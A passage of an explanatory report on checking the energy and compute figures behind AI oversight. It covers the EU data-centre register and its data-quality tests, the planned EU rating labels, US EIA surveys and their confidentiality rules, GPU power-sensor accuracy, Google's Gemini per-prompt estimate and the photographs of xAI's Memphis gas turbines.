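| July 2025 | The first public analysis appears |

The Commission defined the figures after the year had ended, so an operator that had lacked the right meters could no longer collect the data. For this round only, operators could leave out any figures, including both energy totals, they were unable to collect for technical reasons.

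The reporting deadline fell eight and a half months after the end of 2023. Ten months later, the Publications Office of the EU published the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), a study by the consultancy EY and two research institutes, AIT and Borderstep. By then, the data on electricity use in January 2023 were 30 months old. At the growth rates given earlier, the largest training runs had grown about elevenfold since the end of 2023.

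The study could not check individual sites because the Commission gave the consultants anonymised data that showed only which country each site was in. They could not compare a suspicious figure with an electricity bill or ask the operator about it. Some national authorities had experts review unusual entries, but most figures had probably still not been checked.

The consultants counted 770 reporting sites out of an estimated 2,199, or 35%. Coverage varied widely between countries:

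| Country | Estimated sites | Sites reporting | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |
| EU | 2,199 | 770 | 35% |

Six member states had no usable data. Cyprus, Czechia, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia had no reporting sites, and Estonia supplied only ranges for three sites. Another five countries had one or two reporting sites each.

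The 770 data centres that reported were 35% of the consultants' total of 2,199, but the compliance rate is unknown because nobody knows how many had to report. No country could supply a full count of its data centres. The consultants relied mainly on Data Center Map, an online directory to which operators submit their own entries, and couldn't use it to separate sites above the 500 kW threshold from smaller ones. Of the 770, 608 declared a capacity above the threshold. If half of the 2,199 were too small to be covered, those 608 would represent a compliance rate of about 55%.

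In the Netherlands, only 39 of the 85 reporting sites declared more than 500 kW, largely because many others left their capacity blank. An authority cannot tell from a report without this figure whether the operator had to file it.

### Simple comparisons and range checks

The consultants first compared pairs of figures from the same site. At least 95.7% of entries passed each of their twelve tests, which included these:

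| Test | Entries that passed |
|---|---|
| Total energy is at least as high as computing energy | 99.1% |
| Energy from backup generators is at most a fifth of the total | 98.8% |
| Capacity in kilowatts is no higher than annual energy in kilowatt-hours | 97.2% |
| Renewable energy is no higher than total energy | 96.1% |

These high pass rates offer limited reassurance because the tests can be very lenient. In the capacity test, a 1,000 kW site passes if it used at least 1,000 kWh in the whole year, which its equipment would use in one hour at full power. Nearly 3% of entries still failed.

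The generator test is also very loose. The average site reported about 193,000 kWh from backup generators, which is 1% of average total energy and far below the test's limit of a fifth. Yet people the consultants interviewed suggested that this average was very inaccurate.

The consultants then tested whether four ratios fell within expected ranges:

| Ratio | Sites judged reliable | Sites judged potentially unreliable |
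|---|---|---|
| Power per square metre | 88.4% | 80 |
| Full-load hours | 68.7% | 183 |
| PUE | 86.1% | 94 |
| Water use per unit of computing energy | 93.5% | 42 |
| Overall | 76.8% | 151 |

They counted missing values as unreliable, so some of these failures are blanks rather than errors.

The overall result is hard to interpret because the consultants do not explain how they combined the four tests. They judged 183 sites potentially unreliable on full-load hours alone but only 151 overall, so a site could apparently fail a test and still count as reliable. The share of sites that passed all four was probably no higher than 68.7%.

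They also asked people at a workshop whether the average PUE matched their expectations. Over half said it did, while 34% thought it could be lower. This check has limited value because the workshop was for the same industry that supplied the figures.

### Testing the averages by hand

Full-load hours are a site's annual energy use divided by its capacity. They show how long the equipment would have to run at full power to use that much energy, and they cannot exceed the 8,760 hours in a year. The published averages and medians for computing equipment give very different results:

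Averages: 15,457,020 kWh ÷ 17,075 kW ≈ 905 hours

Medians: 5,378,639 kWh ÷ 1,287 kW ≈ 4,180 hours

The medians suggest that equipment runs at about 48% of capacity, which is believable. The averages suggest about 10%, which would mean that European operators had bought roughly ten times as much equipment as they needed.

In this data, average capacity is 13 times the median, while average computing energy is only 2.9 times the median. Some of each gap is natural, because a few data centres are enormous and very large values raise an average much more than a median. But enormous sites should raise average capacity and average energy by similar proportions, so something has inflated the capacity figures without inflating the energy figures.

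The study's size classes also suggest that the overall average of 17 MW is too high. Only 55 sites reported a capacity above 10 MW. Even if every smaller site were at the top of its size class, those 55 would need to average about 167 MW to produce that overall figure. Their combined capacity would then be 9.2 gigawatts (GW), but the computing equipment at all the reporting sites drew only about 1.3 GW on average.

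Unit errors could easily cause this. If an operator enters the capacity of a 2 MW site in watts, in a field meant for kilowatts, it declares 2 GW. About five such entries among 700 would be enough to lower full-load hours from 4,180 to 905. Some low values may be genuine, for example at a new site that has installed its servers but barely used them. Without the individual reports, outsiders cannot tell how much each cause contributed.

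Averages and medians are a rough test in any case, because they do not describe any actual site. Take three data centres:

| Site | Capacity | Annual computing energy | Full-load hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 MW | 8 GWh | 8,000 |
| B | 2 MW | 2 GWh | 1,000 |
| C | 10 MW | 10 GWh | 1,000 |

Dividing the median energy use (8 GWh) by the median capacity (2 MW) gives 4,000 hours, which matches none of the three sites. Dividing the averages gives about 1,540 hours, because the largest site has the most weight. In the EU data, some sites also have only one of the two fields filled in, so the two averages may not cover the same sites.

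The consultants' own test avoids these problems by calculating full-load hours for each site. They report that implausible values were typically below 50 hours or above 8,760. If those were the limits, a site with the median capacity could report anything from 64 MWh to 11.3 GWh and pass. An operator that used 5.4 GWh at such a site and reported a fifth of it would show about 840 hours, well within the range. The test is good at finding misplaced decimal points but would miss most deliberate understatement.

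### Why figures were missing or wrong

Over half of the reporting sites were colocation data centres, where the operator provides the building, power and cooling, and tenants install their own servers. The Commission's study gives this arrangement as one reason some operators did not report. Tenants hold the data on their machines, and contracts often forbid the operator from sharing it.

This explanation accounts well for missing data on servers but less well for missing data on energy. The regulation requires operators to measure computing energy at the backup power systems that feed the servers, and the operator of a shared site would normally run those systems itself. Of the sites that reported, about 97% gave a figure for total energy and 96% gave one for computing energy.

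Renting data centre space matters for AI oversight because the building's operator knows how much electricity a developer's chips use but may know nothing about the models they train. The register includes a measure of server performance, but the consultants thought it might be too vague to capture servers built around GPUs, the chips most developers use to train AI.

Governments caused some of the gaps. Germany and the Netherlands submitted their data late, and Ireland struggled to set up a system to collect it. The European portal had no automatic checks, so an operator that typed watts instead of kilowatts received no warning. In a workshop poll with 71 answers, three-quarters rated the reporting scheme difficult or fairly difficult.

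Most of these problems should shrink as operators gain experience. The consultants list faulty measurements, typing mistakes and confusion over units among the likely causes, but not deliberate misreporting. Operators had little reason to lie in this round because the EU kept each site's figures secret and set no limit on a site's energy use.

### Later rounds and the sustainability label

Reports on 2024 were due in May 2025 and reports on 2025 in May 2026. Both deadlines fell four and a half months after the end of the year covered, a shorter delay than in the first round. The consultants had not finished analysing the 2023 data when the reports on 2024 were due, and the European Commission issued a new guide for operators in September 2025, too late for those reports.

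On 21 September 2026 the European Commission adopted its *Commission Delegated Regulation establishing a common Union rating scheme for data centres* (2026). The European Parliament and the Council then had two months to examine it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU eyes tighter control on data centre power as demand surges* (2026). The scheme turns the reported figures into a public label for each site, like those on fridges and washing machines. *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), by the law firm Linklaters, describes the July draft, which grades sites from A to G for PUE and water use. The database would issue the first labels by 15 August 2027.

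The March draft, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), set out how authorities would check the figures. The database would test entries for logical errors and warn the operator, and national reporting schemes would run the same tests. National authorities would then have from 15 May to 15 August to examine the reports and confirm that reporting in their country was complete.

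If the authorities used those three months well, they could check a site's figures within seven and a half months of the end of the year. But the draft gave them only "the opportunity" to do so, without setting a minimum number of sites to check or requiring anyone to visit a data centre or compare a report with a utility's records. If a country failed to confirm its reports in time, the previous year's labels would stay valid until 31 December at the latest.

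Both drafts listed auditing, in full or in part, among the changes the Commission could consider when it reviewed the scheme. The March draft set the first review for March 2029, and the July draft moved it to the end of 2028. Under either timetable, the EU would issue at least two years of labels based on figures that no outside auditor had to examine.

By then, the figures will matter more to operators. Linklaters expects banks and public purchasers to use the labels. The Commission also plans to propose minimum performance standards for data centres in the second quarter of 2027 (ManagEnergy, *EU takes steps to rate and set minimum standards for data centres*, 2026). An operator that reports a poor PUE could then lose business or break the law.

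A data centre could improve its grade with a small lie. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act supplementing Directive (EU) 2023/1791* (2026), published with the March draft, set the PUE limit for a B at 1.25. A site with a PUE of 1.27 could reach that limit by overstating its computing energy by 1.6%, too small an error for any range check to detect.

A site's grade can also change when the measurement rules change, even if its figures are accurate. The July draft required operators to measure computing energy at the racks that hold the servers, instead of further upstream. This should make PUE figures worse, not better as Linklaters expects, because upstream readings also count energy lost before it reaches the racks. Suppose a site uses 12.5 GWh in total, of which 10 GWh leaves the backup power system and 9.7 GWh reaches the racks. Its PUE is 1.25 measured upstream and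 1.29 measured at the racks, so its grade would drop from B to C without the site using any more energy.

The industry has publicly complained that the scheme is unfair. *EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026), a statement from the technology trade association CCIA, criticised it on the day the Commission adopted it. The first round's data partly supports the complaint, since the average PUE was 1.64 for sites of 500 to 1,000 kW and 1.21 for those above 10 MW. Sites in hot places also need more cooling, however well they are run. The March draft proposed grading every site on the same scale and publishing an explanatory document with the labels to put such differences in context.

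### The dispute over secrecy

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive requires member states to make data centre operators publish information about each site, including its energy use, except for trade secrets and other confidential business information. But the 2024 regulation requires the Commission and member states to keep every figure for an individual site in the European database confidential, on the ground that disclosure affects the operator's commercial interests. The public gets only national and EU-wide totals and averages.

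Operators have a reasonable case for secrecy. Electricity is one of their largest costs, so a competitor that knew a site's consumption and capacity could estimate its expenses and how much space it had left to sell. In a building with a single tenant, the operator's figures would also reveal information about the tenant's business. Confidentiality may also encourage more accurate reports, since an operator has less reason to make its figures look better if nobody outside government will see them.

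Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative newsroom, has challenged the secrecy in a filing under the Aarhus Convention. This 1998 treaty, which binds the EU, gives the public a right to environmental information held by authorities. Authorities can refuse a request to protect commercial confidentiality, but they must interpret that exception narrowly and take account of the public interest in disclosure. The Commission's regulation is hard to reconcile with these requirements because it classifies all site-level figures as commercially sensitive before anyone has assessed whether disclosing a particular figure would do harm.

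The convention gives its strongest protection to information on emissions. Electricity use may not qualify, because the emissions usually occur at a power station elsewhere. Fuel burned in a data centre's own generators is more likely to qualify.

The commercial argument for keeping each site's figures confidential also weakens with time, because a competitor would learn much less from a site's energy use two years ago than from its use last month. Publishing the figures after a fixed delay would meet much of the industry's objection and still let researchers compare them with other evidence.

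The March draft partly relaxed confidentiality by exempting whatever appears on the label. But PUE is a ratio, so a 1 MW site and a 500 MW site can both score 1.2. To estimate how much computation a site could have done, an outsider would need its total energy use or its capacity, and Linklaters lists neither among the label's contents.

Totals can also reveal individual figures when few sites report. Croatia, Hungary, Latvia and Malta each had one reporting site in the first round, so a national total for any of them would be that site's figure. The regulation requires at least three sites only for averages by size or type of data centre, but the consultants applied the same minimum to countries.

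Each site's figures are kept from the public, but the regulation gives the Commission, which includes the AI Office, access to them. If a site reported 60 GWh and a developer's declared training runs there explained only 7 GWh, the AI Office would have reason to ask about the rest. It is less clear whether the office could lawfully use the data this way. The regulation describes the data as a basis for planning and for assessing sustainability, and a company facing a fine would probably argue that these purposes do not cover AI enforcement.

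### American surveys, from cryptocurrency to data centres

The United States has relied mainly on electricity suppliers for consumption figures. Utilities file an annual return with the EIA, Form EIA-861, which has traditionally divided their sales into broad groups such as residential, commercial and industrial customers. Data centres are counted in these groups with offices, shops and factories, so their consumption is not shown separately. If utilities reported sales to data centres separately, the EIA could compare operators' own figures with those from the utilities.

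The EIA's first attempt at a direct survey of a similar industry failed within weeks. In January 2024 it obtained emergency approval for a mandatory survey of cryptocurrency miners, companies that run large halls of specialised chips to earn digital currency. The emergency approval let it skip the usual public comment period. The Texas Blockchain Council, a trade group, and the mining company Riot Platforms sued in February, arguing that there was no emergency. A federal judge in Texas temporarily halted the survey, and the EIA soon agreed to abandon it and destroy the answers it had already received.

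The lawsuit showed that companies can stop the collection of energy data before a regulator has any figures to check. It was mainly about procedure, so it didn't establish that miners or data centres could refuse a survey approved in the normal way.

In 2026 the EIA ran voluntary pilot surveys of data centres. A pilot can show which questions operators can answer and whether they understand the definitions, but it is a poor basis for estimating national consumption because the companies that respond may differ from those that don't. The EU's consultants suspected this kind of bias in the data on sites below 500 kW, most of which had no legal duty to report. Smaller sites are usually less efficient, but these had a slightly lower average PUE than the next size up, and the consultants thought that more ambitious operators had probably volunteered.

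On 27 November 2026 the EIA published a notice in the Federal Register proposing Form EIA-872, an annual survey of data centres of 1 MW and above. By the same rough measure as before, 1 MW supplies about 1,000 H100s, which would need about 290 days to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and nearly eight years to reach the 10²⁶ in California's and New York's laws. Any single site that could train a frontier model in a reasonable time is therefore far above the survey's 1 MW cutoff.

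This time the EIA is using the ordinary procedure. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, an agency normally takes public comments for 60 days before sending its form to the White House budget office, which must allow another 30 days for comments before it decides. The EIA is therefore very unlikely to get approval before late February 2027. Because the survey would be annual, it would also have the same built-in delay as the EU's register.

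### Using survey answers against an operator

How useful the American figures could be to an AI regulator depends on what the EIA legally promises respondents when it collects them. The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA) allows a federal agency to promise that it will use answers only for statistics. The agency then cannot disclose an identifiable answer for any other purpose, including regulation, law enforcement and court proceedings against the respondent, without the respondent's consent. An official who knowingly breaks this rule can go to prison.

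Suppose a data centre told the EIA that it had used 500 GWh, while the developer that ran it told the Commerce Department that it had carried out no large training run. Anyone who saw both reports would notice the contradiction, but CIPSEA would bar the EIA from giving Commerce the energy figure, even to suggest a closer look. The EIA could ask the operator to correct an implausible answer, and it could publish state or regional totals that did not reveal any one site's figure.

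Statisticians have good reason to want this protection. A company that knows its answer cannot lead to a fine has less incentive to falsify it, so national totals are likely to be more accurate. But the government may hold an accurate figure and be unable to use it against a company that has given a false one elsewhere.

The EIA does not promise CIPSEA protection for all its surveys. When it doesn't, the Federal Energy Administration Act requires it to give company-level data to other federal agencies that request it for official use, which can include enforcement. A regulator could then compare an operator's energy report with a developer's account of its training runs, but operators would know this was possible when they filled in the form.

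## Energy figures published by AI developers

Some AI developers publish energy figures that no law requires. The best known is Google's August 2025 estimate that a typical text prompt to its Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), roughly what a television uses in nine seconds.

Faulty instruments can make such figures wrong by 5% to 40% or more. The choice of what to count can change them even more. Google's paper, for example, gives 0.10 Wh for the same prompt under a narrower reporting boundary. No independent party had verified either number by December 2026.

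### Sensors that sample a quarter of the time

Nvidia builds a power sensor into its AI chips, and engineers read it with a program called nvidia-smi. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips, including ten H100s. For the chips in their own laboratory, they also fitted an external meter that took 5,000 readings a second between the power supply and the chip. They ran a program that switched the chip between high and low power and compared the sensor's readings with the meter's.

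Under a steady load, the sensor's readings were usually within 5% of the meter's. Nvidia states in its documentation that the sensor is accurate to within 5 watts, but the error grows with the power, so the reading for an H100 drawing 700 watts could be off by 35 watts. The sensor measures current through a small resistor, and these resistors vary slightly from chip to chip.

A changing load causes much larger errors. The A100's sensor gives a new reading every 100 milliseconds, but each reading covers only 25 milliseconds. The H100 does the same when set to show instantaneous power, but by default it shows a one-second average.

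A program that repeatedly draws 700 watts for 25 milliseconds and then 200 watts for 75 averages 325 watts. If the sensor's window always falls on the busy part, nvidia-smi shows 700 watts, more than twice the true average. If it always falls on the quiet part, nvidia-smi shows 200 watts, which is 38% too low. Users cannot control where the window falls, because the sensor's cycle starts when the machine boots. In one test, the same program on the same A100 produced readings from 80 to 200 watts.

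Energy is power multiplied by time, so these errors carry over to energy figures. When Yang and colleagues ran nine ordinary programs once each, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and up to about 70%. They then repeated each program many times, added short pauses so that the sensor's window fell on different parts of the work, and discarded the initial readings. This cut the average error to about 5%, which is roughly what the resistor alone would cause.

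A long training run should be easier to measure than a short program. Over 78 days, a sensor that updates ten times a second gives 67 million readings. These will cover every part of the work unless the work repeats in step with the sensor's updates. The resistor errors of 16,384 chips should also largely cancel out if the chips do not share a bias.

Auditors would still need to know what each sensor covers. On Nvidia's GH200, which combines a GPU and an ordinary processor, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" reading covered both, although its label suggested only the GPU.

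### Software estimates against a meter at the wall

Many researchers estimate energy use with CodeCarbon, a free program that reads the power sensors in a computer's processor and GPU. Fischer (2025), in *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, compared its estimates with readings from a cheap energy meter plugged into the wall. A camera photographed the meter's display at the start and end of each test. On a workstation with an RTX 4090, a GPU sold mainly for gaming, Fischer ran 30 image classifiers for two minutes each and 20 language models for 15 minutes each, and averaged three runs of every test.

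CodeCarbon's figures were consistently 20–30% below the true energy use, which was therefore 1.25 to 1.43 times the reported figure. The tool didn't count losses in the power supply or the energy used by fans and other parts that have no sensors.

Fischer also tested a simpler method, which multiplies the running time by the chip's rated power. Its estimates were up to 40% too high for small models and up to 40% too low for large ones. Some of the error arose because the calculator assumed 300 watts for the RTX 4090, which Nvidia rates at 450. With one large model, the whole workstation drew 534 watts.

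Earlier tests found similar errors for CodeCarbon and larger ones for another tool, Eco2AI. *How to estimate carbon footprint when training deep learning models?* (2023) reports that CodeCarbon's figures were between 80% and 102% of the meter's, and Eco2AI's were between 50% and 68%. Eco2AI tries to count only the energy that one program uses, while the meter covers the whole machine.

CodeCarbon can be less accurate when it has no sensor to read. *The Environmental Cost of LLMs in AIED* (2026), a paper on AI in education, reports that the tool then assumes the hardware is drawing half its rated power. If a chip were actually drawing 85% of its rated power, the middle value in the earlier Llama calculation, CodeCarbon would underestimate its energy use by 41%.

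Because CodeCarbon's error was nearly always in the same direction, an auditor could partly correct for it. Fischer suggests building a correction into the software. But a correction factor measured on one workstation running finished models may not suit a data centre that trains new models on servers with eight GPUs each. Large developers also have access to better instruments.

### What Google counted

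Google measured power at its machines' power supplies. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, first identified every model that served the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and route prompts. They added up the energy of the machines running each model, allowed for cooling and other overhead using the PUE, and divided by the number of prompts. For May 2025, this gave:

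| Part of the total | Energy per prompt |
|---|---|
| AI chips while working | 0.14 Wh |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 Wh |
| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods | 0.02 Wh |
| Cooling, power conversion and other overhead | 0.02 Wh |
| Total | 0.24 Wh |

The lower figure, 0.10 Wh, follows the method of a typical laboratory benchmark. It includes only the energy used by the AI chips, which reduces the total from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and only the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which reduces it to 0.10 Wh. Elsworth and colleagues present this figure to show how much energy narrower methods leave out. A company that wanted a flattering number could have published the 0.10 Wh figure without stating anything false.

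The wider figure still excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the networks that carry the prompts, and it covers only text. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) reports that Google started with text prompts because people had asked about them most consistently. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that "Gemini Apps" leaves out other AI products, such as the AI answers in Google Search, but praises Google's paper as the first such breakdown for a system in worldwide use.

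### Why the median hides heavy use

Google published a median because a small share of prompts use far more energy than the rest and would pull up an average. It calculated the median from each model's average energy per prompt rather than from the energy of individual prompts. It ranked the models from lowest to highest average and published the average for the model that served the prompt in the middle.

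Suppose three models answer 100 prompts:

| Model | Prompts | Energy per prompt | Total energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 60 | 0.24 Wh | 14.4 Wh |
| Medium | 30 | 1 Wh | 30 Wh |
| Heavy | 10 | 10 Wh | 100 Wh |

Google's method gives a median of 0.24 Wh, while the mean is 1.44 Wh, six times as high. If the heavy model's energy use doubled, the total would rise from 144 to 244 Wh, but the median would not change.

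The median can also fall without any model becoming more efficient. If the light model had served only 45 of the 100 prompts and the medium model 45, the median would have been 1 Wh. It would drop to 0.24 Wh once the light model served more than half of the prompts. Google says its median fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, and attributes most of the fall to better models. It lists distillation into smaller models as a likely cause, so part of the fall may come from moving users to smaller models.

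A 33-fold fall to Google's figure of 0.24 Wh implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. In 2023 the researcher Alex de Vries estimated 3 Wh for a prompt to OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which is less than half of that earlier figure but now looks high beside 0.24 Wh. A per-prompt figure can therefore be accurate when a company measures it and badly out of date a year later.

Some prompts use far more energy than the median. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, gave the example of asking Gemini to summarise dozens of books, according to an article quoted in the forum discussion *Google has released data on how much energy an AI prompt uses*. Agents can use even more. In *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, Couch (2026) estimated the energy used per token and applied the estimate to logs of Couch's own work with Anthropic's Claude Code. Willison (2026), in a post of the same title,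 reports the result as equivalent to about 4,400 typical queries a day, or 1.3 kilowatt-hours at 0.3 Wh per query.

The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather made a similar calculation in 2026 and found that a median agent prompt used about 600 times as much energy as a chatbot query. At 0.24 Wh per chatbot query, that is 144 watt-hours, but Fast Company Middle East reported it as 150 kilowatt-hours, about a thousand times too high. The same kind of unit error probably affected some entries in the EU's register.

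### The critics and Google's answer

Two researchers whose work Google cited objected to the paper. Calma, in *Google says a typical AI text prompt only uses 5 drops*, quotes Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, as saying that Google was "hiding the critical information". Ren and de Vries (now de Vries-Gao) had three main complaints:

- Google counted the 0.26 millilitres of water that its data centres use for cooling, but not the water that power stations use to generate the electricity.
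- It compared its median with earlier averages, and did not publish the length of the median prompt.
- It published emissions only after allowing for its purchases of clean energy.

The first complaint is fair, but it explains little of the gap between Google's figure and Ren's earlier estimate of 10 to 50 millilitres. PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* cites an International Energy Agency estimate that 60% of data centres' water use is indirect. Adding that share would raise Google's figure to about 0.65 millilitres. Most of the gap must come from other differences, such as the much older model that Ren's team studied.

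The complaint about averages matters more to anyone estimating Google's total energy use, because multiplying a median by the number of prompts does not give the total. Mytton thinks the median was justified but wanted Google to also publish percentiles and energy per token, which would have shown how much energy the heaviest prompts use.

Google told Calma that it was open to submitting the paper for peer review, and declined to answer other questions on the record. A footnote in the announcement, *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (Vahdat and Dean, 2025), states that no independent third party had verified the data. In 2026 Google was still using the May 2025 analysis on its sustainability website, with a similar note. The reporting delay was under three months, but by December 2026 the checking delay had passed 15 months and was still growing. In November, *Today I learned a single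 Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) described the continuing argument about water.

### Rival figures

| Source | Figure for one reply | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Google, August 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Median, measured by Google with a published method |
| OpenAI, June 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Average, with no published method |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | About 0.3 Wh | Outside estimate for ChatGPT running GPT-4o |
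| Epoch AI, separate estimate | About 0.6 Wh | Outside estimate for a free chatbot, with a share of the energy used to develop the model |
| Mistral, July 2025 | 1.14 g of CO₂ equivalent and 45 ml of water | Peer-reviewed life-cycle study of a 400-token reply |

The closeness of the first three figures is weak evidence that any of them is right. Google's is a median, OpenAI's is an average, and they describe different products. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave the company's figure in a blog post without explaining what it included. The two companies' figures differ by a factor of 1.4, while the choice of measurement boundary alone changed Google's result by a factor of 2.4.

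Mistral, a French developer, came closest to an outside check. It worked with France's environmental agency, ADEME, and a consultancy, and its study was peer reviewed. Mistral reported a footprint of 20,400 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent for its Large 2 model, including training. But it gave figures for emissions and water instead of electricity, so an overseer would need to know which power grids supplied Mistral to estimate computation from them.

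Outsiders cannot directly measure the energy use of Gemini or ChatGPT, because the models run only on machines that the companies control. They can measure models that anyone can download, but the results depend on the test. Elsworth and colleagues cite two measurements of the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, one of about 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other of about 0.28 Wh. Some benchmarks process prompts one at a time, while a commercial service processes many together and so wastes less of each chip's capacity.

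Company-wide totals are more useful to an overseer. Google's electricity use rose from 31 terawatt-hours in 2024 to 43 in 2025, as Joshi (2026) notes in *Google's exponential path to climate-wrecking digital bloat*. At 0.24 Wh per prompt, the extra 12 terawatt-hours would cover 50 trillion prompts, or about 17 a day for every person on Earth, so ordinary chat messages do not explain the increase. Training, video, agents, Google's cloud customers and its other services must account for most of it, but the total does not show how much went to each.

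### Clean-energy purchases and reported emissions

A renewable energy certificate is proof that a generator produced one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity. The generator can sell the certificate separately from the electricity, so a company can buy certificates from a wind farm while its data centre runs on whatever the local grid supplies.

Companies therefore calculate emissions in two ways. A location-based figure uses the average emissions of the grids where the company consumes electricity. A market-based figure gives the company credit for the clean energy it has bought. For 2024, Google's location-based rate was 345 grams of CO₂ equivalent per kilowatt-hour, and its purchases reduced the market-based rate to 94. For a 0.24 Wh prompt, the two methods give:

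Location-based: 0.24 Wh × 345 g/kWh ≈ 0.083 g

Market-based: 0.24 Wh × 94 g/kWh ≈ 0.023 g

Google's published 0.03 grams is the second figure plus a share of the emissions from making the hardware. Ren and de Vries-Gao argue that Google should have given both versions, as is expected under the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the main international standard. Google's paper includes both rates, so readers can do the calculation themselves, but few would think to do it.

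The electricity used is 0.24 Wh under either method, so market-based emissions are a poor guide to computation. In 2025 Google's electricity use rose by 37% while emissions from its operations and purchased power fell by 2%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. An overseer who watched only those emissions would have concluded that Google's computing had shrunk slightly. Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 lists market-based emissions of zero for training the 405B model, although the chips alone used roughly 20 gigawatt-hours.

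Buying clean energy may help the climate, particularly if it pays for new wind or solar farms, but an overseer interested in compute should ask for kilowatt-hours.

### An outside estimate that was 88 times too high

Independent researchers also make mistakes when they lack a company's data. In 2019 Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum, then at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, estimated the emissions from a neural architecture search that Google researchers had run. In this kind of search, a computer tries many model designs to find a good one. They estimated about 284 tonnes of CO₂ equivalent, and their comparison to the lifetime emissions of five cars became famous.

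In 2021 David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes. Strubell's team had assumed that the search trained full-sized models, when it had used much smaller ones to compare designs. This made the estimate 18.7 times too high. The team had also assumed typical hardware and an average data centre. Google's chips and site were more efficient, so these assumptions inflated the estimate by a further factor of nearly five.

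The correction took two years and depended on records that only Google held. David So, who co-wrote it, had led the original search. Patterson and colleagues explained the error convincingly, but their figure of 3.2 tonnes was self-reported, and outsiders could check it no better than the earlier figure of 284 tonnes.

### How much developers disclose

Most developers publish less than Google did. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gave 13 companies scores from 0 to 100 for what they disclose about their main models. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Ten of the 13 disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, such as energy use. Companies can also withdraw voluntary figures, and Joshi notes that Amazon stopped publishing its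 electricity data a few years ago.

In *From Claim to Check*, Chaudhury examined 61 public claims by 12 AI developers and found that a reader could verify only 21% of them, or about 13, from the information released alongside. The usual problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and no access to what a reader would need to repeat the tests. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule applied a looser standard to 412 claims in model cards and evaluation reports and judged 38.1% of them well supported.

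Both audits covered claims about topics such as performance and safety, so their percentages do not apply to energy figures, but the same problems are easy to find there. Altman gave his figure of 0.34 Wh without specifying what counts as a query or which equipment it includes. Google explains its method in detail, and a reader can confirm that the parts add up to 0.24 Wh, but only Google has the power readings and prompt counts behind them.

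## The Memphis gas turbines: a declared number checked from the air

Outsiders without access to a company's power meters can sometimes check its reported figures by photographing its power plant. In 2024 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre, later named Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, and ran it partly on gas turbines. In January 2025 it applied for a permit covering 15 of them. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center (SELC), a non-profit law firm representing opponents of the project, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines at the site.

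The photographs showed how many turbines there were, but not that xAI had filed a false number, because the company and local officials maintained that temporary turbines needed no permit.

### Ten months from installation to photographs

The dates below come mostly from Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI*, which gives the opponents' account:

| Date | Event | Time since the announcement |
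|---|---|---|
| 5 June 2024 | The Chamber of Commerce announces the data centre, and xAI starts installing turbines shortly afterwards | |
| 1 August 2024 | SELC asks the Shelby County Health Department for the site's permits, and the department finds none | 2 months |
| January 2025 | xAI applies for a permit to run 15 turbines around the clock | 7 months |
| 9 April 2025 | SELC publishes photographs of 35 turbines | 10 months |
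| 24 April 2025 | SELC obtains thermal images showing more than 30 turbines running | 10½ months |
| 2 July 2025 | The health department approves the 15 turbines | 13 months |
| 15 December 2025 | The local air pollution board dismisses an appeal | 18 months |

If the permit application counts as xAI's report, the reporting delay was about seven months and the checking delay was about three, for a total verification lag of about ten months. E&E News' *Musk’s xAI gets air permit for Memphis supercomputer* puts the reporting delay at six months.

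The records request produced results much sooner than the photographs. Within two months of the announcement, SELC learned from it that turbines reported by local residents had no permits. But SELC couldn't use the request to find out how many turbines there were, because no filing listed them. That August, SELC wrote to the health department asking it to investigate.

### What the two numbers counted

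The 15 turbines in the application were meant to be permanent. In a news report quoted by Willison, xAI's environmental consultant, Shannon Lynn, said that temporary sources of pollution could stay for up to 364 days without a permit, and that this rule covered the 35 turbines already on site. The two sides therefore agreed on the number of turbines but disagreed about the law, which in compute reporting would be a disagreement about the reporting boundary.

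SELC lawyer Patrick Anderson said in June 2025 that no such exemption applied to turbines, and that xAI had passed 364 days anyway (Fortune, 2025).

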